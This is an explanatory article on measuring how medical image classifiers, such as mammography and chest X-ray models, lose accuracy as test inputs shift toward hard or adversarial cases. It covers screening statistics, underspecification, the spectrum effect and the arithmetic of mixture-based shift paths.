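# Measuring how a classifier degrades as its inputs shift toward adversarial cases

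## What a degradation curve measures

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". A degradation curve is a graph of how well a classifier performs as its test inputs become harder or less familiar. Developers usually test a classifier on data much like its training data, while security researchers often test it on inputs built to defeat it. To measure performance between these extremes, the tester moves the inputs in steps from ordinary cases toward difficult ones and records the performance at each step. The method is useful in medical imaging, where scanners and patients differ between hospitals, and in malware detection and baggage screening, where opponents change the inputs on purpose.

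### Scores, thresholds and errors

A mammography program, for example, reads X-ray images of the breast and flags some for further review. It gives each woman a score, and a higher score means stronger signs of cancer. Somebody has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the deployed program classifies a case as positive.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested such a program, made by Google, on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. They followed the women's records for 39 months to learn who had cancer, and 2,001 did. That makes the prevalence, the share of people tested who have the condition, 1.7%. Two more numbers describe the program's decisions at its threshold:

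- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags. The program's was 0.541, against 0.437 for the first human reader.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. The program's was 0.943, against 0.952 for the human.

It helps to turn these into women. Of every 1,000 screened, about 17 had cancer, and the program flagged 9 of them. It also flagged about 56 of the 983 who did not. So of the 65 women flagged, roughly one in seven had cancer. That fraction is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and it follows from the other three numbers:

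PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A PPV of 14% is normal for screening, because PPV falls as prevalence falls, even when the classifier is equally good. In PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany, 17.9% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis when radiologists had AI support, compared with 14.9% when they did not, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

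The sensitivity of 0.541 depends on which cancers Kelly and colleagues counted. They included cancers that surfaced between screening rounds and cancers found only at the next round, three years later. When they counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the same program's sensitivity was 0.913. Any performance figure depends in this way on how somebody decided who was really ill.

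All of these measures except prevalence depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The mammography program reached 0.978 for cancers found at screening.

Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay the same despite a serious problem. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, but more women land above the threshold. Something close to this happened when Kelly and colleagues ran the program on live cases at two services in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect anyone's care. The AUC was 0.98, as it had been on the older images, so a graph of AUC over those years would have been flat. But the thresholds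 came from data about eight years old, and the program flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with the 3.8% and 5.3% recalled by the first human readers. The team had wanted to stay within two percentage points of the human rate. After they moved the thresholds, the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

### How new data differ from old

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later used on. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) sort the shifts that affect medical images by what has changed. They distinguish the image from the patient's anatomy, which it measures imperfectly, and from the label, such as a diagnosis.

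| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How anatomy turns into an image | A new scanner, or a different imaging protocol |
| Population | The mix of anatomies | Older patients, or a different ethnic mix |
| Prevalence | How common the condition is | A general screening clinic in place of a specialist ward |
| Annotation | The label that a given image receives | Trainees in place of senior radiologists |
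| Manifestation | How the condition shows up in the body | Collapsed lungs with different typical causes |

Annotation shift and manifestation shift change the relation between image and label, so a classifier that has learned the old relation perfectly can still be wrong. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for either shift without strong assumptions about the change.

In practice, different kinds of shift tend to occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain-tumour model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, which a hospital then uses on ordinary scans of a broader group, so both the images and the patients differ. The British mammography data may include a real example. The program's recall rate was 10.9% for women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's scanner, against 6.3% for those imaged on the older model. The scanner is the most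 obvious possible cause, though the two groups of women may also have differed.

Telling the causes apart matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a new scanner can change a model's scores in much the same way as a rise in disease prevalence. If the hospital responds to the new scanner by correcting for a change in prevalence, it may make the model worse. Testers therefore have good reason to vary one kind of shift at a time.

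### Hard cases with and without an opponent

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, a malware author might rewrite a file until the antivirus program passes it. A scanner upgrade is not adversarial, because nobody intends it to fool a classifier. A natural hard case is an unaltered real input that classifiers or experts often get wrong.

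Screening produces natural hard cases. In the British study, 336 women had interval cancers, which are cancers found between two screening rounds. Human readers had cleared these women's mammograms. The program flagged 25.0% of them, compared with 91.3% for cancers that screening had caught. Some of the images may have contained no visible sign of cancer, so 100% is not a reasonable expectation.

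A test can shift toward naturally occurring hard inputs, such as interval cancers, or toward adversarial ones, but the resulting error rates mean different things. Interval cancers occur at a fairly steady rate, so a hospital can estimate how many it will miss by multiplying the error rate on them by how often they occur. This calculation doesn't work for adversarial inputs, because their frequency and difficulty depend on how much effort an opponent puts in, and an opponent who learns of a weak spot will target it again.

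### The trouble with a single score

If performance on familiar data predicted performance everywhere else, nobody would need the steps in between. It does predict it, up to a point.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, trained two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested both on X-rays from another hospital system. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, DenseNet had the higher AUC on the Stanford X-rays (0.935 to 0.914) but the lower AUC on those from the other system (0.810 to 0.836). Choosing between them by their Stanford scores would have meant choosing the model that did worse at the other system.

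The evidence for that reversal is weak. The home test set had only 202 images, the two models' confidence intervals overlap in both places, and for a second condition, fluid around the lungs, the models performed almost equally throughout. The evidence that performance fell is much stronger. In three of the four pairings of model and condition, the home and away intervals do not overlap. Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible reason for DenseNet's larger drop. The model relied mainly on the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 confident correct detections, and it relied on the same region in all 8 of its confident false alarms. These few images suggest but do not establish that it learned where collapsed lungs tended to be at Stanford.

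A larger comparison gives more support to the idea that models that score better on their source data also tend to score better elsewhere. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) compared the AUC of 44 chest X-ray models on their source data with their AUC on three outside datasets, and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.83. Correlations of that size still leave between 30% and 40% of the variation among models unexplained. The models also varied widely in quality, and a correlation across strong and weak models together is little help to a hospital choosing between two strong ones.

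The size of the drop also depends on the measure. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes models trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, whose AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 on two American datasets. Their area under the precision–recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity, fell by more than 0.5. Because PPV changes with prevalence, part of such a drop can come from a different share of sick patients, with no change in how well the model ranks them. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) makes the same point about plain accuracy, one of the most common measures in the field.

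Even on data like the training data, a classifier's average performance can hide a group of cases it handles poorly. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) estimated each patient's probability of having a disease before the X-ray. Models tended to do worse among patients for whom this probability was higher.

### Underspecification

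The models compared so far had different designs, so it is not surprising that they degrade differently. More worryingly, models produced by the same training procedure can also degrade differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers treat these models as interchangeable because their test scores match, but they may perform differently on new data.

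One of their experiments used models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The team trained ten models with the same data and design, changing only the random seed in fine-tuning, the final stage of training. The seed is an arbitrary number that determines the random elements of training. The team measured each model's AUC on a standard test set of 3,712 images, and again on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

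The ten models had nearly identical AUCs on the standard set, but their AUCs varied more on the new camera. A smaller test set by itself makes AUC noisier, so the team tested whether the extra spread was real and got z = 2.47 and p = 0.007. That is decent evidence from a small experiment. The models' calibration, the match between a score and the actual frequency of disease, also diverged on the new camera. As a result, the same operating threshold could produce quite different numbers of referrals from models that had performed almost identically on the standard set.

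The pattern also appeared outside retinal imaging. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plain-language account of the work, describes skin-condition models whose overall accuracy was stable across seeds while their accuracy for particular skin types was not. It also describes fifty models trained on everyday photographs, again differing only by seed, whose scores varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of blurred or otherwise corrupted images than on clean ones. D'Amour and colleagues describe a small adversarial shift that harms one model but not other, equally good models.

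The random seed used in training can change which of two models scores higher. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected earlier measurements from medical imaging, in which the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. If it is 0.01 for each of two models, the standard deviation of the difference between them is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. A lead of 0.01 is then smaller than one standard error, and there is nearly a one-in-four chance that the true order is the reverse. A bigger test set cannot reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from training. Sanchez and colleagues warn that their figures come from datasets of a few hundred cases and may be too pessimistic for large ones.

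A degradation curve from a stepwise test of one trained model describes only that model. To draw conclusions about a design or training method, a tester has to train several models with it and look at how much their curves vary.

### From a score to a curve

The retinal experiment compared two points, the familiar cameras and the unfamiliar one. A degradation curve shows how performance changes between two such points, and it requires three things.

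A degradation curve plots a classifier's performance against the severity of the shift in its inputs. Severity is a test set's position on a shift path, which is the rule that produces the intermediate test sets between ordinary data and the adversarial end. The path supplies test sets D₀ through D_K, where D₀ is ordinary data and D_k has severity k. The tester freezes the classifier and its operating threshold, computes the same performance measure M on every set, and plots M(D_k) against k.

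A path can simply change the mix of images in the test set. PadChest contains images from two scanners, and Roschewitz and colleagues built test sets in which one scanner's share was 25% or 75%, instead of the original 42%. They were studying how to detect shifts, but plotting a classifier's sensitivity across a series of such sets would give a degradation curve. Other paths alter every image by increasing amounts, for instance by adding noise.

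Severity usually has no natural unit. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) allows any severity numbers that keep the test sets in order. Severity 4 is therefore not necessarily twice as bad as severity 2, and the steepness of a curve partly depends on how the tester spaced the steps. Two models can be compared on the same path, but severity 3 on a noise path can't be compared with severity 3 on a scanner path.

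In this invented example, two classifiers read mammograms, and the table gives the sensitivity of each at a fixed threshold. We assume both hold their specificity at 0.94 throughout, since otherwise a model could keep its sensitivity up by flagging nearly everyone.

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Classifier B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

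A and B score about the same on ordinary data and at the highest severity. But at severity 2, A misses 13 out of 100 women with cancer, while B misses 34. A is never worse than B at any severity tested. However, most of A's decline comes in the last step, so a hospital monitoring its results would get little warning.

Li and colleagues draw the same contrast between two patterns of decline whose endpoints match, and they found steep drops in their own experiments. They added noise to images of handwritten digits in ten equal steps. Among small networks trained in the conventional way, those that did best at the fourth step averaged 77.8% accuracy there, 47.7% at the fifth and 26.5% at the sixth. Digits are very different from mammograms, but the example shows that a classifier can do well at one severity and much worse at the next.

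People want such a curve to help them choose the safer model and to forecast how well a given model will do in use. The choice only requires the curves to rank the models correctly over the severities that matter, as they do in the invented example. The forecast requires much more, because someone has to know whether a real clinic lies on the path at all and, if so, where.

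## Choosing the hard cases and the route to them

Before drawing a degradation curve, an evaluator has to choose the hard end, which is the set of difficult inputs toward which the test moves. There are four main candidates: images with optimised pixel changes, images with the worst combination of plausible acquisition faults, natural hard cases, and data from a difficult real site. They differ in who or what could produce them and in how the correct answer for each image is known, so the same low score can be alarming on one and almost meaningless on another.

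### Hard ends that take a search

An optimised pixel change starts from a real image, such as a photograph of a mole. A program calculates which way to adjust each pixel to make the classifier more wrong, makes a tiny adjustment, and repeats. The perturbation budget is the largest change the tester allows, and it is usually too small for people to see. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, did this to classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, reducing their accuracy from between 88% and 95% to zero.

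Adversarial chest X-rays are easy to label, because an invisible change to the image doesn't alter the diagnosis, but they are much harder to produce outside a laboratory. An attacker has to get to the image file before the classifier does, and needs either the classifier itself or a close imitation to practise on. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 papers on such attacks. They consider full access to a particular hospital's model and data unrealistic, but only five of the papers tested an attacker with less than full access.

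A poor score means a skilled attacker with the right access could control the classifier's output. It means little for ordinary patients, because this kind of noise has almost no chance of arising by accident, as Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) stress in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*.

Acquisition faults are closer to what happens in hospitals. A scanner can make one part of an image too bright, a viewer can display it with odd contrast, and an export program can shrink and compress it. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for the combination of these faults that most harms a model's performance, while keeping the altered image similar to the original by a standard measure. The program was tested on four models that classify images by matching them with written descriptions, using 100 images with disease and 100 without for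 each type of scan. One model's accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 85.5% to 28.0%. When the program could use only one type of fault, that model's accuracy fell to 68.0% with uneven brightness, 52.0% with export faults and 40.0% with display faults.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chains of faults do more damage than single faults. Their method partly guarantees that result, because for each image it keeps the most harmful of seven options, three of which are the single faults. The 28.0% accuracy also needs careful interpretation. Half the images showed disease, so random guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy fell far below that because the search uses the correct answer for each image to pick settings that push the model away from it, whereas the errors from a faulty scanner don't depend on whether the patient is sick.

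The original images' labels still apply as long as the disease stays visible, but a similarity score can't guarantee that. A small, faint tumour could vanish while the rest of the image hardly changes. If the labels hold, a poor score means that the model fails on images ordinary equipment could produce. The search doesn't show how often ordinary equipment would produce them. It also helps to compare a poor score with the model's score on unaltered images. On unaltered abdominal CT scans, the four models scored between 50.0% and 57.5%, so they had little ability to lose.

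### Hard ends that turn up by themselves

Some hard cases arise naturally from disease and anatomy, such as the interval cancers in the British mammography study. Labeling those cancers took years of follow-up.

The way a tester picks cases can determine the result in advance. Human readers had cleared all the women with interval cancers, so they score zero on that set, and the program's 25% doesn't show that it reads mammograms better than they do. Similarly, if a tester collects the images that one classifier got wrong, that classifier will score very badly on them and the others will score well, even if all of them make equally many mistakes overall. It is safer to define "hard" by something like tumour size than by the errors of a system under test.

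Some cases are hard because nobody is sure of the answer. Ghamizi and colleagues note that radiologists often disagree about chest X-rays, and that the CheXpert collection has a separate label for "uncertain". On these cases, a poor score may reflect uncertainty in the labels as much as errors by the classifier. If a biopsy or later records have settled the diagnosis, a poor score means that the classifier misses a known kind of patient.

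A difficult real site might be a hospital with older scanners, sicker patients or unusual practices. Its labels come from its own records, which different hospitals keep differently. In one of the collections that Ghamizi and colleagues used, a program assigned the labels, and in another, physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand. Part of a drop in score between two sites can therefore come from the labels. A poor score at a site is still direct evidence that the classifier isn't ready for use there, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause or about how the classifier would perform at another hospital.

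### Does medicine have adversaries?

Whether a test of a medical classifier should include hard cases found by search depends on whether anyone would search for them in practice. The argument that someone would is mostly about money. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and insurers want proof that the procedure was necessary.

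Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a classifier calls it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma, but the insurer could check for a mismatch, because skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays can be nearly as individual as fingerprints. An invisible change to the right patient's image would pass that check. If the dermatologist altered only images of borderline moles, even an expert reviewer would struggle to object. Similarly, a drug company could alter scans so that tumours seem to shrink, and an insurer could alter retinal images to avoid paying for surgery.

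All of this was hypothetical. In 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found such sophisticated attacks in health care, but they could document doctors adjusting what they bill for. Some doctors "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. In a milder example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination, and to list the component conditions, such as high blood pressure, instead. The codes on such a claim are all true. These practices are good evidence that people adapt their paperwork to whoever reviews it, but rather weak evidence that they would tamper with pixels.

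Finlayson (2019), the policy paper's lead author, gave one of the best replies in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*. Finlayson asked whether such attacks were the biggest concern for machine learning in health care, answered "Nowhere close!", and listed distribution shift among the first problems that came to mind. Most of that shift comes from changes such as a scanner upgrade or an ageing population, with no adversary involved. Finlayson also couldn't find any insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals, and so knew of no such system to attack.

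That last point is now out of date, at least in dentistry. Anthem told insurance brokers in *We're adding augmented intelligence to improve dental claim processing* that it was starting to use software to help check X-rays against the rules of a patient's plan, with human oversight. *AI-Driven Transformation of Dental Benefits* (Balaban, Vidone and colleagues, 2021) had described a more automatic version, in which software approves the claims that meet the criteria and sends the rest to a dentist. Three of the paper's seven authors worked for Overjet, a dental AI company, which may explain their enthusiasm. But this design creates an incentive to submit images that satisfy the software, because those images never reach a human reviewer.

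In a regulators' survey of 93 companies, 84% of the health insurers that responded used AI or machine learning, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), though that figure covers many tasks and isn't specific to images. Legislators in twenty states introduced bills on AI in dental claims in 2025, generally to keep humans involved, and at least two passed, according to ADA News's *37 dental insurance reform laws passed in 2025* (2025).

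### Real incidents and laboratory tests

People have sent misleading medical images to insurers. In March 2022 a federal jury convicted a Wisconsin dentist of fraud, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Wisconsin (*Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements*, 2022). The dentist broke patients' teeth with a drill, X-rayed the damage and sent the images to insurers to justify crowns. The insurers assumed the images showed the teeth before treatment. Between 2016 and 2019, the dentist billed more than $4.2 million for crowns.

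The announcement mentions no classifier, and it isn't clear that a better one would have helped. The X-rays were genuine, and software that reported a broken tooth would have been right. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the machine captures it, so that investigators can spot later changes, but these images would have matched their fingerprints. So would the images in a simpler fraud that Delta Dental describes in *The intelligent future of dental insurance*, in which a dentist submits one X-ray for several claims. An insurer can catch that fraud by comparing images with each other, however well its software recognises decay.

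Generated images are a newer worry, and the evidence on them comes from the laboratory. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. When the researchers showed them images from ChatGPT without explaining the purpose and then asked whether anything seemed unusual, only 41% of the radiologists noticed that some were artificial. Once they knew this, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average.

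A fake X-ray needn't be hard to diagnose. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that radiologists' accuracy on the clinical findings was about 92% for both fake and real images. Such images test whether someone checks where a picture came from, so they would be a poor choice of hard cases for measuring how diagnostic accuracy falls.

There is still no well-known case of anyone using optimised pixel changes against a deployed medical classifier. For a screening programme that reads its own hospitals' images, natural hard cases and difficult sites are therefore the better choice. Deliberate manipulation is a greater concern when the sender gains from a particular answer, as with an insurance claim, but even then the most likely attack may be modest. Finlayson expected that many doctors who would never submit a fake would feel comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most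 favourable of several they had taken. An unaltered image chosen this way can still be adversarial. An insurer could test for this by taking several genuine images of each patient and scoring the classifier on the one it handles worst.

### The spectrum effect

After choosing a hard end, the evaluator has to describe the ordinary data at the other end, including its mix of cases, because that mix can greatly change an error rate even when skill stays the same. Ghamizi and colleagues cite Garland's finding that radiologists made errors on 32% of abnormal chest X-rays, but had a daily error rate of only 3% to 4% when normal X-rays were counted too. If they made almost no errors on normal X-rays, those two figures fit a workload in which about one X-ray in nine was abnormal.

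That is simple dilution, and reporting sensitivity and specificity separately solves it. The spectrum effect is harder to handle because it changes sensitivity and specificity themselves. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein made this argument in 1978, in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*. Researchers often try a new test on people who are plainly ill and people who are plainly well. Advanced disease gives strong signals, so the test catches nearly all of it and its sensitivity looks high. Healthy volunteers rarely have other conditions that resemble the disease, so there are few false alarms and specificity looks high too. When doctors then use the test on people with early disease or a similar condition, both figures can fall.

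Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992) measured the effect in *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*. They studied a dipstick test for urinary infection in 366 patients, grouped by how likely the doctor had thought an infection was before the test.

| Infection seemed | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 107 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Unlikely | 259 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

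Both groups were tested with the same dipstick. It detected infection more often in infected patients with clear symptoms than in infected patients without them, but it also gave more false positives among uninfected patients who had seemed likely to have an infection. The 0.56 is imprecise because few people in the "unlikely" group were infected, though the contrast is large.

Similarly, in mammography, the British program did far better on cancers that screening had caught than on interval cancers, so its sensitivity depends heavily on how many of each the test set contains. An evaluator should report that mix for severity 0 so that readers can interpret the curve's starting point. The evaluator should choose the healthy cases with the same care. If a test adds subtle cancers at each step but keeps the same easy healthy cases, specificity will stay flat, and the classifier will seem better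 at avoiding false alarms than it is.

### Reader studies with extra cancers

Cancer is so rare in breast screening that a set of images with a realistic mix of cases is hard to assemble. At the prevalence in the British study, a researcher would need mammograms from nearly 6,000 women to get 100 cancers. Studies in which radiologists read a fixed set of images therefore tend to be enriched, meaning that the organisers include a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see.

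Enrichment saves much reading, but it changes how people read. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over several months. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

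Extra cancers in a test set may make radiologists more alert, but they don't affect a frozen classifier, which scores each image separately. An enriched study can therefore overstate radiologists' sensitivity relative to the classifier's. The problem grows if the tester asks radiologists to read every test set on a shift path, since they may notice that the cases are getting harder and adjust. Shuffling the sets together would at least hide the order.

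The study of generated X-rays was also enriched, since half its images were fake. Suppose that radiologists correctly identified 75% of fakes and 75% of real images, and that one in 1,000 X-rays sent to an insurer was fake. About one in every 330 images they flagged would be fake.

### Four shift paths

The type of hard case limits how a tester can shift the inputs toward it. A tester can add noise to an image gradually, but can't gradually turn a mammogram without an interval cancer into one with it, because there is no halfway point between the two. To shift a test set toward interval cancers in steps, the tester has to change how many of those cases it contains or how much weight each one gets.

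When a program searches for harmful changes, the tester can raise severity by allowing bigger changes or a longer search. It is best to vary one at a time. If both vary along the same curve, readers can't tell whether the classifier failed because the images changed more or because the search was more thorough. Ghamizi and colleagues used five sizes of change, from 0.5 to 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, and five lengths of search, from 1 round to 50. Chen and colleagues held their similarity limit fixed and found more failures with longer searches, but the gains tapered off after a moderate number of rounds.

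| Shift path | What grows with severity | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rising share of hard cases | The fraction of the test set that comes from the hard end | How does performance change as hard cases become more common? |
| Reweighting of existing cases | How much chosen kinds of case count toward the result | How would the classifier do with a different mix of the patients already in the test set? |
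| Growing change to each image | The size of a stated alteration, such as blur or noise | How much of this alteration can the classifier tolerate? |
| Growing effort to find the worst change | The length of the search, with the perturbation budget fixed | How hard would an opponent have to work to make the classifier fail? |

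## Raising the share of hard cases

The simplest shift path mixes ordinary cases with hard ones. Let P stand for ordinary data and Q for the hard end. At severity t, a number between 0 and 1, each test case comes from Q with probability t and from P otherwise:

P_t = (1 − t)P + tQ

At t = 0.2, for example, about one case in five is hard. The images stay the same along this path, and only their proportions change.

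### Why accuracy follows a straight line

A frozen classifier gives a hard image the same answer whether the rest of the test set is easy or hard. If its accuracy is A_P on ordinary cases and A_Q on hard ones, its accuracy on the mixture is

A(t) = (1 − t)A_P + tA_Q

A classifier's accuracy changes linearly with the share of hard cases in the test set. If it gets 90% of ordinary cases and 60% of hard cases right, it will get 75% of a half-and-half mixture right, so testers can calculate that figure without building the mixture. If a measured point falls off the line, the cause is chance or a mistake in assembling the test set. A tester with a limited number of images should therefore use them to measure accuracy precisely on ordinary cases alone and on hard cases alone. This doesn't apply to human readers, whose alertness can change with the mix, or to software that adjusts itself to each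 batch of images.

In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained ten neural networks to recognise pneumonia in small chest X-rays of children aged one to five. The test set had 624 images, 62.5% of them showing pneumonia. The team applied one of five alterations (noise, contrast, rotation, tilt or blur) to a random 20% of these images, then to 40%, 60%, 80% and finally all of them. The rule for each alteration stayed the same, so only the share of altered images grew. For every combination of alteration and share, the team made 200 test sets with different random selections of images and averaged the results.

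The networks misclassified 15.3% of the unaltered images. Their error rate rose as the share of rotated, tilted or blurred images grew. It rose less with noise and hardly changed with contrast. Measuring the error at the four intermediate shares took 4,000 test sets (4 shares × 5 alterations × 200), but the expected error at each share can be calculated from the errors at 0% and 100%.

The straight line also means that a low overall error rate can hide failure on the altered images. With 20% of the images altered, the error rate stayed below 20%, which Chuah and colleagues consider acceptable. They suggest that a classifier may still perform reasonably if a fifth of its images come from a different clinic or machine. But a network that called every rotated image pneumonia would be wrong on 37.5% of them, the share without the disease. If a fifth of the test images were rotated, its overall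 error would be 0.8 × 15.3% + 0.2 × 37.5%, or 19.7%. That is still within the acceptable range, though the network would be useless for every child whose X-ray was rotated.

The real networks may have leaned toward positive answers. As the share of altered images grew, their PPV tended to fall, as it would with extra false alarms, while their sensitivity stayed high. Chuah and colleagues suggest instead that the networks had begun to favour negative answers, but that bias would have lowered sensitivity.

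The useful number from such a test is the slope of the line, which is the gap in error between its two ends. When the team retrained the networks with 20% of the training images rotated, error hardly rose as they rotated more of the test images.

### Measures that bend

AUC behaves differently because it is computed over pairs of cases, one positive and one negative. If P and Q contain the same proportion of positives, each member of a pair is hard with probability t, so there are four kinds of pair.

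| Positive case | Negative case | How often this pair occurs | Chance that the positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | (1 − t)² | U_PP |
| Ordinary | Hard | t(1 − t) | U_PQ |
| Hard | Ordinary | t(1 − t) | U_QP |
| Hard | Hard | t² | U_QQ |

Adding them up gives

AUC(t) = (1 − t)²U_PP + t(1 − t)(U_PQ + U_QP) + t²U_QQ

This is quadratic in t, so the AUC can dip in the middle of the range even when it is high at both ends. For example, suppose a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, and the AUC is 0.95 on each scanner's images. Sick patients from the old scanner outrank healthy patients from the new one only 70% of the time, while sick patients from the new scanner outrank healthy patients from the old one almost always. With half the images from each scanner, the AUC is (0.95 + 0.70 + 1.00 + 0.95) / 4, or 0.90. A hospital that had replaced half its scanners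 would see this drop, but separate tests on each scanner would not show it. The tester can calculate all four terms without building mixed test sets, by comparing scores across the two original sets as well as within them.

PPV follows a curve for another reason. As the share of hard cases rises, true alarms and total alarms each change in a straight line, but their ratio, the PPV, doesn't. Suppose a classifier raises 15 true and 60 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary cases, and 5 true and 195 false alarms per 1,000 hard ones. Its PPV is 20% on ordinary cases and 2.5% on hard ones. In an even mix, it raises 10 true and 127.5 false alarms per 1,000 cases, so the PPV is 7.3%, well below the 11.25% that a straight line would give. PPV drops quickly at first because hard cases produce more alarms than the same number of ordinary ones.

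If the proportion of positives differs between the hard and easy cases, sensitivity, specificity and AUC also become ratios of quantities that change with t, so their plots against t can curve. The easiest remedy is to mix positives and negatives separately, each with a hard share of t.

### Accuracy by level of difficulty

A mixture treats the hard end as a single block, though some of its cases are much harder than others. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, sort cases into levels of difficulty and write accuracy as a sum over the levels:

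accuracy = Σ_h p(h) × A(h)

A classifier's overall accuracy is the sum of p(h)A(h) over all difficulty levels h, where p(h) is the share of cases at level h and A(h) is the classifier's accuracy on them. Plotting A(h) against h gives a difficulty curve. If a tester makes a test harder by drawing more cases from the difficult levels, p(h) changes but A(h) doesn't. Anyone who knows the ordinary shares can therefore put them back into the sum and recover the ordinary accuracy.

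An invented example shows the arithmetic.

| Level | Accuracy | Ordinary share | Share in hardened test | Weight to undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 70% | 35% | 2 |
| Medium | 90% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Hard | 60% | 5% | 40% | 0.125 |

Accuracy is 94.1% with the ordinary shares (0.70 × 98% + 0.25 × 90% + 0.05 × 60%) and 80.8% on the hardened test. Counting each easy case in the hardened test twice and each hard case as an eighth of a case brings the figure back to 94.1%. The hardened test is still worth running because it measures accuracy on hard cases much more precisely. In a test of 1,000 images, having 400 hard cases instead of 50 cuts the standard error of the 60% accuracy estimate from about 7 percentage points to about 2.4.

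Reweighting recovers the original accuracy only if the tester draws cases within each level just as before. Suppose the tester instead chose the hard cases because this particular model had failed on many of them, and the model scores only 20% on those chosen. The hardened test now gives 64.8%, and reweighting gives 92.1%. That estimate is only two points too low, but it puts the model's error rate at 7.9% instead of 5.9%, which is a third too high. For a clinic where 20% of cases were hard, the same selection would make the estimate eight points too low. No choice of weights for the three levels can correct this, because the hard cases in the test no longer represent hard cases in general.

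Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the idea on three standard image collections: CIFAR10 (60,000 small colour photographs of objects), Fashion-MNIST (70,000 pictures of clothing) and MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits). They rated each image by how often a collection of earlier models got it wrong, and divided the ratings into five levels. They set aside a quarter of each collection as ordinary data and used the rest as a reserve of hard images. From these they built three kinds of hard set:

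- The simple set was half ordinary images and half the hardest images from the reserve.
- The balanced set was similar, but its hardest images included the same number from each class.
- The double set also had far fewer easy images, with none at the easiest level.

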